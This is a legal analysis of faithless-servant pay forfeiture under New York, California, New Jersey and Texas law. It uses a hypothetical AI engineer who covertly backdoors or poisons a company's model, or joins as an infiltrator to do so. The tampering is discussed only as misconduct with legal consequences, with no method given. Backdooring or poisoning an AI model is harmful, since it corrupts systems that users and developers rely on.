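New York courts justify the rule as a deterrent. In *Diamond v. Oreamuno* (1969), the Court of Appeals said that a claim for breach of fiduciary duty is meant to prevent disloyalty as well as compensate for it, by removing "all inducement" for agents to deal for themselves in their principals' affairs. If the employer could recover only its losses, an agent whose scheme did no harm would keep his full pay, and other agents might think the risk worth taking.

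The law firm THSH, in *A New York Appellate Court's Recent Decision* (2018), points out that forfeiture is useful in practice because an employer can often show what a disloyal employee did and for how long, but not what it cost. An AI company that finds a backdoor before anyone has used it would probably be in that position.

### Two standards for forfeiture

New York courts have two tests for whether misconduct is serious enough for an employee to forfeit her pay, and have never reconciled the two. One comes from *Turner v. Kouwenhoven* (1885), in which the Court of Appeals remarked that forfeiture requires misconduct that "substantially violates the contract of service". A later court restated this test, saying that the disloyalty must permeate the employee's service "in its most material and substantial part".

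Under the other test, from *Murray*, an employee forfeits her pay if she acts against her employer in the matter she is handling or conceals an interest in that matter. Any breach of the duty of loyalty or good faith seems to be enough.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, observed in 2003 that the state's highest court had not mentioned the *Turner* remark since making it. Lower courts have often used it, though. Federal judges have tended to avoid choosing between the two tests by finding that the employee fails both, and in 2020 a federal judge in *Babbitt v. Koeppel Nissan* still described the conflict as unresolved, according to Pospis Law's *“Faithless Servant Doctrine” Claim Dismissed*.

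The choice matters in two situations. Under *Turner*, courts have refused forfeiture where the employee committed a single disloyal act, or where the employer knew about the behaviour and tolerated it. If a company suspects tampering, a few weeks of quiet monitoring to gather evidence would hardly count as toleration, but keeping the engineer on for months after learning what she had done would weaken its case.

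#### Mistakes, malice and conscience

The *Turner* court also said that "mistake, misapprehension or neglect" does not justify forfeiture. A 2023 decision, *White Management v. Aley*, reached the same result, according to the law blog New York Business Divorce. A restaurant executive emailed financial data about his own restaurants to a possible buyer without removing figures for his father-in-law's companies, which sued him. The judge found that the disclosure was inadvertent and dismissed the claim. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a bad reward function keeps her pay, even if it accidentally makes the model loyal to someone.

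The employer does not have to prove that the engineer intended to defraud it. The Second Circuit rejected the lack of such intent as a defence in *Phansalkar*, where the employee had knowingly kept benefits that belonged to his firm but had not actively hidden them. An engineer who corrupts training data because she thinks the model is dangerous also acts knowingly. Under *Murray*, she has acted adversely to her employer in the work it gave her, and her good motive seems unlikely to let her keep her pay.

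Most faithless servants in the reported cases wanted money, and they stole, took secret commissions or helped a competitor. Sabotage out of spite looks different, but it closely resembles destroying company files, which Davis+Gilbert's *Keeping the Faith…less Servant Doctrine Alive* (2021) lists among the acts that can support a claim. An engineer who ruins a model's weights does similar damage to something far more valuable than most files.

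### Which pay a court counts

*Phansalkar* contains the fullest account of the calculation. Rohit Phansalkar was an investment banker at Andersen Weinroth, a small merchant bank whose staff had to hand over any fees or shares they received for sitting on other companies' boards. On 15 October 1999 he received 40,000 share options from one such company and did not report them. He kept quiet about further benefits until he left in June 2000.

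The trial judge made him forfeit only the pay from the deals in which he had been disloyal. He still won a judgment of more than $4.4 million for shares in Millenium Cell, a hydrogen-fuel company, because he had done nothing wrong in that deal. The Second Circuit reversed the decision and ordered him to forfeit everything the firm had awarded him after 15 October 1999.

Forfeiture therefore runs from the date of the first disloyal act. Phansalkar kept his earlier salary, and the hypothetical engineer would keep whatever she earned before 1 March 2026. A company that can prove only a later act recovers less, so it has a reason to search its logs for the earliest suspicious change.

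#### Shares

Phansalkar forfeited about eleven weeks' salary at $250,000 a year, or a little over $50,000. The Millenium Cell shares were worth many times as much. He argued that they weren't pay because he had bought them with his own money. The court disagreed, since his employers had offered them at a discount to reward him and persuade him to stay. He lost the shares, but the firm had to return the $60,000 he had invested.

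An AI engineer's restricted stock fits this reasoning better than Phansalkar's shares did, because she pays nothing for it and receives it for staying in the job. Her best argument against forfeiture is that the company promised her the shares before she tampered with the model. The opinion refers in some places to pay "awarded" after the first disloyal act and in others to pay "received" after it. That difference had no effect on Phansalkar's shares.

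The company can respond persuasively that she had to work through 2026 before the shares vested, so they were partly payment for that year's service. Phansalkar's firm had also promised his salary earlier, and he still lost the part that covered the weeks after 15 October. New York courts have said that forfeiture covers compensation "deferred or otherwise". Still, the Second Circuit was predicting state law, and it cited a 1994 New York appellate decision that had left open whether the doctrine applies to an employee's rights under stock option agreements.

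The value of the shares could also change. Phansalkar had sold his shares in another company, and the court thought the profit on the sale was probably the right measure. If the engineer's vested shares double in price before she sells them, the company would have grounds to ask for the higher figure.

#### Pay that a contract fixes task by task

A disloyal agent can keep some pay under an exception that the Second Circuit created in 1985 in *Musico v. Champion Credit*. It has three conditions:

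- The contract sets the agent's pay for each task, as with a commission on each sale.
- The agent did nothing wrong in some of the tasks.
- Disloyalty in the other tasks did not taint or interfere with the honest ones.

In *Musico*, the agents worked under four separate contracts and lost their pay on two. In a later case, *Sequa v. GBJ*, a consultant earned a fee on each of more than forty leasing deals, was disloyal in one, and lost only the fee for that deal.

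The exception does not help a salaried engineer. It might help a freelancer who supplies training examples at a fixed price per batch and poisons one batch in twenty, but she would struggle to meet the third condition. Developers train a single model on all the batches, so the poisoned one may spoil what the company got from the other nineteen. She would have a better claim to her fee for a separate job, such as writing documentation.

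### Binghamton's parks director

*City of Binghamton v. Whalen* (reproduced by FindLaw, 2016) shows how the rule works for someone on an ordinary public salary. John Whalen was the city's director of parks and recreation and collected fees for it. In April 2014 he pleaded guilty to grand larceny, admitting that he had stolen more than $50,000 between January 2007 and November 2012. The city sued to recover all the pay it had given him in those years and asked the court to declare that it no longer owed him the health insurance he had earned through the job.

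The trial judge found Whalen liable but thought there should be a trial on whether he deserved to lose his pay, because he had worked for the city for 35 years and his record was "unblemished" apart from the thefts. An appeal court, the Third Department of the Appellate Division, held that this was an error. Whalen had been persistently disloyal for almost six years, and doing his job well when he was not stealing did not protect him from forfeiture.

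The court also refused to divide Whalen's salary between honest and dishonest tasks. New York courts had allowed that only for people whose contracts set their pay by the task, and judges would otherwise have to decide how much of a general salary to forfeit for each disloyal act. The court ordered Whalen to pay back $316,535.54, all his compensation for the period and more than six times the $50,000 he admitted to exceeding. It released the city from providing his health insurance.

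Under the ruling, Whalen kept his salary from the honest years before 2007 but lost his insurance benefit, which presumably reflected his whole career. An engineer with a long record of good work might therefore lose deferred benefits that she thought she had earned well before she tampered with the model.

The First Department, which covers Manhattan, was equally strict in 2023. According to New York Business Divorce, it held in *Paramount Painting v. Nichtberger* that the doctrine does not require a court to exempt from forfeiture the parts of a salary for which it found no disloyalty.

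### Forfeiture in arbitration

A private arbitrator can also apply the doctrine. In *Matter of Mahn v Major, Lindsey, & Africa, LLC* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2018), legal recruiter Sharon Mahn tried to overturn an arbitration award of about $2.7 million to her former firm. The arbitrator had found that she stole trade secrets and passed confidential job postings to the firm's competitors. According to THSH, the award comprised $1.77 million for more than four years of salary and commissions and over $900,000 for legal fees and costs. Other accounts round the forfeited pay up to $2 million.

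The First Department unanimously upheld the award. According to THSH, the court held that taking back all of Mahn's pay did not violate New York's public policy. The decision supports the doctrine less strongly than *Whalen* does, because a court reviewing an arbitration award may uphold a result it would not have reached itself.

In the 2026 decision *Matter of MLN N.Y. Inc. v Jinong Liu*, a New York court upheld an arbitrator's finding that a man who owned 20 per cent of a restaurant company was a faithless servant. Employees testified that he had misreported their hours, blamed the majority shareholder for it, and urged them to sue the company and give him a fifth of the proceeds. The ruling confirms that the doctrine is still in use, but it also doesn't settle which of the two standards applies.

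An AI company whose employment contracts require arbitration could expect a New York court to uphold an arbitrator's award of full forfeiture. The engineer would then have little chance to argue on appeal that her tampering was a single act.

### What the New York engineer could lose

The table shows how these rules apply to the salary and vested shares the hypothetical engineer received in the year between her first act of tampering and the company's discovery of it.

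| How a court might see her conduct | Salary lost | Salary and vested shares lost |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated episode and not a substantial breach | $0 | $0 |
| Disloyal only during the six weeks of tampering | About $46,000 | About $185,000 |
| Disloyal until the company found out | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

The $185,000 figure assumes that her shares vest evenly through the year. If they all vest on one day, either none of them or the full $1.2 million will vest within those six weeks. A result that depends so heavily on the vesting date is hard to defend, so a court might prefer to spread the shares over the year in which she earned them.

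The table excludes her $2.4 million of unvested shares. She has not yet earned them, and the terms of the grant will normally determine whether she loses them. If a rival paid her to tamper, under *Lamdin* she would have to surrender that money as well as her pay.

### One act or a year of concealment

Whalen stole for almost six years, whereas the engineer stopped tampering after six weeks and then did honest work. The engineer's lawyer would ask the court to apply *Turner* and would cite *Schwartz v. Leonard*, a 1988 case about a lawyer who took files he had been working on out of an office and then started his own practice. The appeal court called this a single act of disloyalty, not a persistent pattern, and ordered no forfeiture. The engineer would argue that her edits were also a single act, since they all served one change to one model.

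The company could cite *Soam v. Trane* (1994) in reply. Mondaq's *The Faithless Servant Doctrine* (2001) recounts that a sales agent for Trane, an air-conditioning manufacturer, sued for unpaid commissions. Trane argued that the agent had promoted a competitor's product on one occasion. The First Department dismissed the claim and said that New York's rule "mandates the forfeiture of all compensation". The decision is hard to reconcile with *Schwartz*.

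Part of the explanation may be that courts are tougher on a disloyal employee who wants unpaid money than on one who faces a demand for repayment, as Mondaq suggests. In the dispute it describes, an employment agency's representative secretly kept the fees for placing two people. In 1992 the First Department threw out her claim for unpaid commissions on other placements, although nobody said she had handled those dishonestly. When the agency then tried to recover commissions it had already paid her, the same court ruled in 1995 that a trial had to decide whether her acts were isolated or part of a persistent pattern. If Mondaq is right, the company would find it easier to withhold the engineer's last bonus than to recover a year of her salary.

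#### Skowron's single trade

The closest case to hers is probably *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron* (2013), which Scheindlin decided as a federal trial judge in Manhattan. Joseph Skowron managed hedge-fund portfolios for Morgan Stanley. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit insider trading and admitted to one instance, in which he sold shares based on secret information. He also admitted lying about it under oath to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Morgan Stanley paid him $31,067,356.76 between April 2007 and December 2010, the period its claim covered.

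Skowron argued that one trade did not permeate nearly four years of work. Scheindlin disagreed and ruled for Morgan Stanley without a trial. She found that his conduct met even the stricter standard, from *Turner*, because he had covered up the trade for years and investing was central to his job. He had to forfeit the full sum, less the restitution he owed from the criminal case.

On this reasoning, an employee who hides a single wrongful act for years can be disloyal for all of that time. The engineer also tampered with the model while doing the work the company had hired her to do, and she drew her salary for months while the company relied on a model she knew was compromised.

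She has some grounds for distinguishing her case from Skowron's. He lied to investigators and arranged for another conspirator to lie as well, while she may simply have said nothing. Morgan Stanley's code of conduct also required employees to report their own violations, and Scheindlin relied on that duty. An AI company would be in a much stronger position if its contracts included a similar rule.

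The company can also use *Phansalkar* to show that the engineer's disloyalty continued. The Second Circuit counted it against Phansalkar that his disloyalty had "persisted boldly through an opportunity to correct" it, when he and a partner listed his interests and he left out the secret ones. An engineer has such an opportunity whenever someone asks her to sign off on a release or explain an odd test result. If she answers falsely in September 2026, the company can point to a new disloyal act long after the tampering ended.

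The court also considered Phansalkar's importance to his firm, where he was one of five main people. A junior engineer among hundreds could argue that her misconduct did not affect the company's core business, but that argument seems weak if the model she altered is the company's main product.

#### Lasting effects and continuing silence

The company might argue more simply that the disloyalty lasted as long as the altered model did. But disloyal conduct can end while the damage continues. A clerk who steals once and repents does not steal again every day that the money is missing. The city in *Whalen* sought only the pay from the years of theft, so the court did not have to consider how much pay, if any, the employee would have forfeited by staying silent after the last theft.

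The engineer's silence supports the claim better than the model's condition does, because her company, unlike the clerk's employer, was still selling the model she had altered.

*Murray* covers an agent who fails to disclose "any interest which would naturally influence his conduct". An engineer who has made the model loyal to herself or taken a rival's money fits that description, because she has a continuing interest in keeping the change in place. A spiteful saboteur fits it much less well, because she has a grievance and a secret but no obvious interest in the model. Her original act still breaches the *Murray* standard, so she would lose her pay for those six weeks, but the company would need another reason to take the rest.

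Courts could reasonably rule either way on the hypothetical engineer. The company seems to have a good chance of recovering the full year's pay if she subverted the model for someone's benefit and misled a colleague about it afterwards. If she made one destructive edit, gained nothing and was never asked about it, a court would have to extend the existing cases to award $1.6 million.

### Stating and proving the claim

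An employer that invokes the doctrine in federal court may have to set out the details at the start. In *Rubio v. BSDB Management*, which Davis+Gilbert describe, an employer accused a worker of exaggerating his and his subordinates' hours. The judge found that the claim had the same elements as fraud, so the employer had to meet the stricter federal rule for pleading fraud. The judge dismissed the claim because the employer had not said when or where the worker made the false reports, or whose hours they concerned.

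A claim about covert tampering will often also look like fraud, so the company should expect to identify the files that changed, the dates, the account that made the changes and the people the engineer misled. A company that knows only that its model behaves strangely and that the engineer was one of thirty people with access is not ready to sue under this rule.

Davis+Gilbert note that negligence claims do not have to meet the stricter rule, but that is little help here because neglect does not lead to forfeiture under *Turner*. The company could instead base its claim on the sabotage itself, as an act against its interests, without alleging that she deceived anyone. It would then risk losing the concealment argument, on which most of the money depends.

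Reciting the legal test is not enough either. In *Babbitt*, a former employee sued for sex discrimination and retaliation, and the employer counterclaimed that she was a faithless servant whose disloyalty had "permeated her services". Pospis Law reports that the judge dismissed the counterclaim because it gave no detail beyond such phrases. Decisions like this give employees some protection against the retaliatory counterclaims that worry DeMott.

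Proving disloyalty is the larger obstacle. Whalen and Skowron had both pleaded guilty to crimes, so their employers could win without a trial, although Binghamton still waited more than three years after the last theft. If an engineer denies everything, the company has no such plea to rely on. New York Business Divorce cites a 2023 appellate ruling, *Bax v. InterEnergy Holdings*, that whether an employee was disloyal enough to lose his salary is generally a question of fact for trial.

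### Is the forfeiture out of proportion?

Critics of the doctrine call it punitive and draconian, and *Sequa* is a good example of why. A consultant disloyally misdescribed an expense of about $29,000 in a deal that earned him $900,000. He asked the Second Circuit to make the penalty proportionate to the harm, but the court made him forfeit the whole fee. It called itself "relatively generous" for letting him keep his fees from the other deals.

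The same court had been more sympathetic in 1944, when, according to Mondaq, it held in *Trounstine v. Bauer, Pogue & Co.* that taking an agent's honestly earned commissions because of his conduct in other transactions would be "mere punishment". *Soam* rejected a similar objection fifty years later, and *Whalen* applied the doctrine in full to a man who earned an average of just over $50,000 a year.

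Courts reply that forfeiture is meant to remove temptation, so it does not have to match the employer's loss. This is fairly convincing for an engineer considering a bribe. If she had to give back only the bribe, getting caught would leave her no worse off than refusing it. The reply is less convincing for someone who tampers out of anger or principle, because she was not tempted by money.

Forfeiture is also a poor measure of how bad the conduct was, because an employee can forfeit years of pay without the finding of especially bad conduct that New York judges require for punitive damages. Mondaq's *“Knowing” And “Intentional” Defalcation Yields Goliath Punitive Damages Award* describes a case in which a car-dealership owner diverted $4.7 million from his own companies. After a trial in late 2025, the judge justified punitive damages by finding "egregious" and "morally reprehensible" misconduct.

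Forfeiture's lack of proportion to the harm can also help the engineer. Two colleagues with the same pay who were disloyal for the same period would forfeit the same amount, even if one slightly weakened a model's coding and the other installed a backdoor that a foreign government later used. In the second case, $1.6 million might be a small fraction of the harm, and the company would have to prove its losses to recover more.

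A rule this severe also affects cases that never reach judgment. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit tells employers in *Suing Disloyal Employees & Agents* (2004) that a supportable claim creates "an enormous incentive" to settle, and says it had already used *Phansalkar* to negotiate with a musician's manager. A guilty engineer might quietly give up her shares to avoid a trial, and so might an innocent one who faced a $1.6 million claim and could not easily prove that someone else had changed the data.

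### Engineers outside New York

The doctrine can apply to people who work in other states. Skowron lived in Connecticut and said he had done most of his work there, so he asked the court to apply Connecticut law. His contract had a clause selecting New York law, but he argued that it covered only claims for breach of contract. Scheindlin applied New York law because the Second Circuit had held earlier in 2013, in *Carco Group v. Maconachy*, that a faithless-servant claim is a contract claim. In *Carco*, that classification also let the employer recover its legal fees under a clause that covered "any breach" of the agreement.

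A company with offices in New York and San Francisco might therefore put a New York choice-of-law clause in every engineer's contract. If the hypothetical engineer works in San Francisco, the company would want New York's stricter rule to apply to her, but California law has its own limits on what an employer can take back.

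## Forfeiture of pay in California and other jurisdictions

An engineer in San Francisco who tampers with a model will probably keep most or all of the salary her company has already paid her. A California court has made disloyal employees repay bonuses, but the state's wage statutes give an employee good arguments for keeping ordinary pay. Since several leading AI companies are based in California, these limits could affect many engineers. New Jersey and Texas let an employer recover salary, but judges there can limit repayment to part of it. Under New York's rule, an employer can recover everything she earned while she was disloyal.

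### Bonuses and salary in California

A California employer would probably start with *J. C. Peacock, Inc. v. Hasko* (1961), which upheld a judgment for about $27,500 against four employees of a machine shop. The general manager, John Hasko, earned $800 a month plus 15 per cent of the yearly profit. He and two colleagues secretly became partners in another machine shop and sent it their employer's work, in one case for over $43,000 more than a fair price. Hasko and the head of accounting also told the owner that the company had made about $220,000 in 1952, well above the true figure, and the owner relied on this when paying the bonuses.

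The employees argued that Hasko should not lose the whole bonus if he had done his job properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Lillie rejected the argument because Hasko's wages and bonus paid for the same service, so the court could not treat the bonus as a separate bargain. Nobody had worked out the true profit, but that didn't matter because the employees had forfeited their bonuses through disloyalty.

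That reasoning ought to cover salary too, which paid for the same disloyal service. But the company had not asked for the salaries back, so the court did not have to decide. Two of the employees had claimed unpaid salary and lost. *Peacock* is therefore better authority for refusing to pay a disloyal employee than for recovering salary already paid.

Lillie also quoted a legal encyclopaedia, which says that an employee's later misconduct does not entitle an employer to recover wages it paid voluntarily, but that the employer can recover overpayments the employee obtained by fraud. On this view, the company could not recover what it paid the hypothetical engineer up to the end of February 2026. From March, it was unknowingly paying someone who had already betrayed it, and it could argue that she obtained those payments by fraud. She would answer that it paid her only the agreed salary, so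 there was no overpayment.

#### The wage statutes

California's wage statutes are the company's main obstacle, and Lillie did not discuss them. Section 221 of the Labor Code bars an employer from collecting or receiving from an employee any part of the wages it has already paid her. According to the headnotes to the California Court of Appeal's *Ralphs Grocery Co. v. Superior Court* (2003), the section's purpose was to stop employers from using secret deductions or kickbacks to pay people less than their stated wages.

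A company that openly sues a proven saboteur could argue that a court-ordered repayment falls outside section 221. The engineer would point to the section's wording, which covers "any part" of her wages. California courts tend to read wage statutes in the employee's favour, so the company should not count on winning.

Withholding her last pay cheque and waiting for her to sue would also be unwise. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that many provisions of the Labor Code let employees sue for prompt payment of wages, and for civil penalties and legal fees. Withholding pay seems to be the easier course for an employer in New York, but in California it could give a guilty engineer a claim against her employer.

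An employer can sometimes raise an employee's disloyalty as a defence to a wage claim. Katten (2010) describes a federal case in New York in which a medical secretary sued for unpaid overtime. The doctors she had worked for alleged that she sent their patients to other doctors in return for kickbacks, and the judge let them argue that this reduced what they owed her. A California company could cite *Peacock* in support of a similar argument about unpaid salary, but it would still have to deal with the state's wage statutes.

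Under section 2860 of the California Labor Code, in the 2010 text that Justia reproduces, everything an employee acquires through her job belongs to her employer, except the compensation the employer owes her. A bribe from a rival would therefore belong to the company, but she would keep her salary unless a court decided that the company owes a disloyal employee nothing.

*Guild Mortgage*, the 2026 decision on the loyalty of ordinary employees, does not settle the question of forfeiture either, because the lender did not ask for its employees' wages back. It complained about lost staff, customers and loan applications. An arbitrator had already ordered its branch manager to pay more than $10.6 million. According to California Employment Law Report, the court refused to follow a 2018 decision that some defendants had read as limiting an employee's obligations to those in her contract.

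#### Vested shares

It is less clear whether the engineer would keep her shares, which are worth three times her salary. The company would compare them to the bonuses in *Peacock*. She would reply that a bonus is something extra, while the shares are most of what the company agreed to pay her. She could add that Hasko's bonus depended on a false profit figure, whereas her shares vested because she stayed in the job.

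The engineer's argument about the false figure is weaker than her argument about time, because Lillie based the forfeiture on disloyalty and not on the miscalculation. Hasko and his partners sent work to their own firm before, during and after the year for which they received bonuses, whereas the engineer tampered with the model for only six weeks.

### Applying New York law to a Californian

Section 925 of the California Labor Code makes it difficult for a company to avoid these limits with a contract clause that selects New York law. An employer may not require someone who mainly lives and works in California, as a condition of employment, to give up the protection of California law in a dispute that arises there, or to take such a dispute to a court or arbitrator in another state.

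The engineer has to ask the court to set the clause aside, however, because it is not automatically void. If she succeeds, the case is heard in California under California law, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. If she doesn't ask, New York's rule could still apply to her.

Section 925 has an exception for an employee whose own lawyer represented her in negotiating which law would apply or where the parties could sue. Allen Matkins' *New California Labor Code Statute Results In Enforceable Covenant Not To Compete* (2018) describes how the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on section 925 in *NuVasive v. Miles* as a basis for enforcing an executive's promise not to compete. California normally refuses to enforce such promises, but the executive's contract selected Delaware law.

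A well-known researcher who hires a lawyer to negotiate a multimillion-dollar offer could fall under this exception without realising it, but a junior engineer who signs a standard offer letter would not. The answer is less clear for an employee whose lawyer advised only on how the shares would be taxed, but that should not be enough, because the exception refers to negotiating the terms on forum and choice of law.

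Section 925 applies only to contracts signed, changed or extended on or after 1 January 2017. An article on JD Supra describes an older contract with a clause requiring lawsuits to be filed in Michigan. The court enforced the clause because there was no evidence that the parties had changed the contract later. Presumably few AI engineers have contracts that old, and a new agreement signed upon promotion might count as a change.

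A company based elsewhere may do better to sue in California from the start. Another article on JD Supra recommends this for trade-secret and contract claims, because the employer could otherwise face overlapping cases in two states and inconsistent results.

#### New York law without a clause

A company incorporated in New York can sometimes get the benefit of New York's rule even if the contract selects another state's law. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Bildman* (Marshall, 2009), Massachusetts's highest court applied New York law to a drug company headquartered in Massachusetts but incorporated in New York, even though the employment contract of its president, Lars Bildman, selected Massachusetts law.

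A jury found that Bildman had defrauded the company, misused its money and sexually harassed its employees. The trial judge still let him keep his pay. She found that his work had been worth what the company paid for it and that taking all his pay would be "disproportionately harsh". Marshall reversed that decision, holding that New York law did not give the judge this choice. Bildman had to forfeit $5,599,097 in salary and $1,180,000 in bonuses.

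The trial judge's method would have favored the hypothetical engineer, who worked honestly for almost eleven months after she stopped tampering. To recover much of her pay, the company would have to show that her work was worth less than it paid her, perhaps because she spent those months improving a model it later had to discard.

*Astra* is unlikely to lead courts to apply New York's rule to many engineers in San Francisco. Bildman was the company's president and a director, and courts commonly apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about the duties of a company's leaders. That reasoning does not readily extend to rank-and-file engineers. Many technology companies are also incorporated in Delaware, so the argument would not let them use New York's rule.

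### Partial forfeiture in New Jersey and Texas

Many courts agree with New York that an employer can seek forfeiture without proving a loss. Patterson (2015) adopted this position for New Jersey's supreme court in *Bruce Kaye v. Alan P. Rosefielde*, citing decisions that applied the law of ten other states, including *Peacock* for California. Patterson also relied on comment d(2) to section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which describes this as "the better rule". According to the comment, an employer can sue for forfeiture as well as use it as a defence against a claim for unpaid wages.

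New Jersey differs from New York on how much pay the employee loses. Alan Rosefielde earned $500,000 a year as chief operating officer of several timeshare companies. He gave himself larger ownership interests than the owner had agreed to, had people forge signatures on property deeds, and lied to a health insurer. He also charged one of the companies $4,000 for a personal trip to Las Vegas. The trial judge found it hard to imagine worse conduct by a corporate officer, but let Rosefielde keep his salary because the companies had not shown that his disloyalty caused them a loss.

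Patterson held that this was an error and sent the case back to the trial judge, who had to consider how much responsibility and pay Rosefielde had, how many times he was disloyal, how far he endangered the business, and how carefully he planned his disloyal acts. The judge could order Rosefielde to repay only what he had earned in the months when he was disloyal. Patterson called the remedy "disgorgement", a word that courts often use for taking back pay an employee has already received.

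The hypothetical engineer has little formal responsibility, which helps her under this test. But she is very well paid, her change may have damaged the company's main product, and she planned and hid it. A New Jersey judge could easily find that she should return at least some of her pay.

The employer needs good records to use this rule. Patterson described an earlier New Jersey case, *Simulation Systems v. Oldham*, in which a company could not recover the pay of an employee who had set up a competing business. The company had no evidence of how often it paid him or in which pay period each disloyal act took place. An AI company will know its payroll dates but may not know exactly when its engineer edited a dataset.

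#### The seriousness of the breach in Texas

Texas gives the judge still more discretion. The leading case is about lawyers, but its rule applies to agents generally. After explosions at a Phillips 66 chemical plant killed 23 workers in 1989, lawyers settled the claims of some 126 people for about $190 million and took more than $60 million in fees. Forty-nine of the clients sued, alleging that the lawyers had settled without their authority and pressed them to accept.

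Like the New York courts, Hecht (1999) saw forfeiture mainly as a deterrent, so in *Burrow v. Arce* he held that the clients could seek it without proving that they had lost money. But in Texas an agent forfeits all or part of their pay only for a "clear and serious" breach. The judge sets the amount after considering when the breach happened, how serious and deliberate it was, how it affected the value of the work, what harm it caused or threatened, and whether other remedies are adequate. A jury may have to settle disputed facts first.

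Two law professors urged the court to allow forfeiture only as a defence when an agent sues for unpaid fees. In their view, a dissatisfied client should end the relationship and stop paying, not wait until the work is finished and then sue. Hecht replied that a client may not learn of the betrayal until the relationship is over. His reply is even more persuasive for secret tampering, since the company keeps paying the engineer only because she has hidden what she did.

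This approach is fairer than New York's to someone who made one small mistake, but its results are hard to predict. Webb and Stribling found in *Ten Years after Burrow v. Arce* that courts had reached varying results when they used Hecht's factors to judge how serious a breach was. A deliberate backdoor would surely be clear and serious, but two Texas judges could reasonably differ on whether the engineer should forfeit six weeks' pay or a year's.

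### The engineer's pay by pay period

The hypothetical engineer tampered with the model during three of her 26 pay periods. Her salary for those periods comes to $46,154, while under New York's rule she could forfeit up to $400,000. The table applies New Jersey's rule to the year from 1 March 2026 and assumes her shares vest evenly.

| Disloyal acts the court finds | Pay periods | Salary lost | Salary and vested shares lost |
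|---|---|---|---|
| One edit on one day | 1 | $15,385 | $61,538 |
| The six weeks of tampering | 3 | $46,154 | $184,615 |
| The tampering and a false answer in September | 4 | $61,538 | $246,154 |
| The tampering and every later period of silence | 26 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

New Jersey's rule is therefore not always milder than New York's. Patterson noted that an employee who is disloyal in every pay period can lose all of his salary. The engineer would lose as much as she would in New York if a court counted her silence as a new breach in each two-week pay period, but she would keep almost nine-tenths of her pay if it counted only her actions.

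The amount she forfeits also depends on payroll details unrelated to her conduct. If the company paid her once a month, as Rosefielde's employers paid him, the same six weeks would fall in March and April and cost her $66,667 in salary. The difference could be much larger for shares. If they vested at the end of each calendar quarter and a court treated the quarter as the pay period, she would have tampered in two quarters and could lose $600,000 in shares.

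#### The San Francisco engineer

In San Francisco, she would most likely keep the $400,000. If a court extended *Peacock* to salary, it would have to decide how much to take. Under the Restatement rule that Lillie quoted, an employee loses pay for honest work only if the contract does not divide the pay between different services or periods. A salary paid every two weeks is divided in that way, so $46,154 is a reasonable estimate of the most she would lose in salary for the tampering itself.

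The outcome for her vested shares is harder to predict. She might keep them all, or lose the $138,462 worth that accrued during the six weeks. A court that treated them exactly like Hasko's bonus could take the full $1.2 million, though this seems the least likely result. Whether she keeps her unvested shares depends on the terms of the grant, as it would in New York.

### An engineer who joined in order to tamper

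An engineer who takes a job in order to tamper with models, perhaps for a foreign intelligence service, has obtained her employment contract by fraud. The company can ask a court to undo the contract, a remedy called rescission. In principle, each side then gives back what it received under the contract, so she would have to return all her pay since her first day, not just her pay since she began tampering.

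The hypothetical engineer's four-year share grant had two years left when the company discovered the tampering, so she would have joined around March 2025. If she had been an infiltrator, her salary and vested shares since then would come to $3.2 million, twice the most she could forfeit under New York's rule. But the company cannot give back two years of her work, so a court would have to decide what that work was worth.

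In *Victoria and Alfred Waterfront v Thotsejane*, a South African judgment of 18 September 2026, an employee had to repay everything. Mondaq reports that the company hired her as chief information officer in 2015 after she concealed three dismissals, one for gross misconduct. She also kept a university job that paid her a full salary until 2017. To get a higher offer, she produced a letter describing a generous promotion at the university, which the university confirmed was invented.

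The Labour Court found that the company would not have hired her if it had known the truth. Senior managers testified that she never delivered a finished piece of work, and the court found that the company had received no value from her. The court awarded the company R1,031,237.46 for her remuneration. She also had to pay about R1.87 million for two consultants whose hiring she had promoted without revealing that they were her business associates.

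A competent infiltrator would be harder to sue on this basis, because she will probably do her ordinary work well to keep the company's trust. She could ask the court to let her keep the value of that work. The company would reply that her good work was how she kept her access, and that it now has to check or replace everything she worked on. The South African judge may have heard little argument of this kind, since the officer did not appear when the trial resumed and filed no closing arguments.

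#### Lies and silence

*Astra* shows that an employer may fail to undo a contract if the employee merely kept quiet about earlier misconduct. Besides forfeiture, the company wanted to undo Bildman's 1993 contract because he had not disclosed his earlier misconduct when he negotiated it. The trial judge refused because Bildman had made no false statement about the misconduct, the company had never asked, and three years had passed. Marshall left that ruling in place, partly because the company was already recovering his salary and bonuses through forfeiture.

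A company therefore improves its position by asking applicants direct questions, such as who else pays them, whether an employer has ever dismissed them, and whether they are acting for anyone else. The South African officer had signed an application form acknowledging that false information would void her contract. An infiltrator would have to lie on such a form, giving the company evidence it could compare with other records.

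She may also commit fraud by signing the contract. In American law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person who makes it never intends to keep it, and she never intends to act loyally. But the company would have to prove what she intended on the day she signed, which would be difficult without evidence such as messages from the people who sent her. A false employment history is much easier to prove. Neither fraud claim is available against the hypothetical engineer, who as far as anyone knows took the job honestly and turned against the company later.

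If an infiltrator got the job by fraud, a California employer could also argue, citing the encyclopaedia passage quoted in Lillie, that the entire salary was an overpayment. Section 221 would still be an obstacle. Shares may be easier to recover than wages. In Rosefielde's case, the trial judge let him keep his salary but cancelled the ownership interests he had acquired in three of the companies.

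## Employment contracts: confidentiality, conduct and equity terms

A company can set its own rules on loyalty in the documents an engineer signs when she joins, rather than leaving a judge to decide what loyalty means. If she breaks those rules, the company can sue her for breach of contract, even in a state where junior staff owe little duty of loyalty. But lawyers wrote most of these documents to stop people from taking secrets to a competitor, and an engineer can tamper with a model without taking anything.

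The documents also govern the hypothetical engineer's shares. She has $2.4 million in unvested shares, more than the $1.6 million she could forfeit under New York's rule for a full year of disloyalty.

### The documents an engineer signs

AI companies rarely publish their employment contracts. Apple's wording is public because Apple quoted it in lawsuits against former engineers, and some of OpenAI's old exit terms are public because former employees gave them to journalists. A new engineer typically receives an offer letter, a confidentiality and invention-assignment agreement, a set of conduct and security policies, and the terms of her shares.

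An engineer's offer letter describes her job, salary and share grant. It rarely contains a rule about models, so tampering breaches it only in the loose sense that she is doing the opposite of the work it describes. The letter matters mainly because American offer letters usually let either side end the employment at any time, so the company can dismiss her if it suspects tampering, without first proving what she did.

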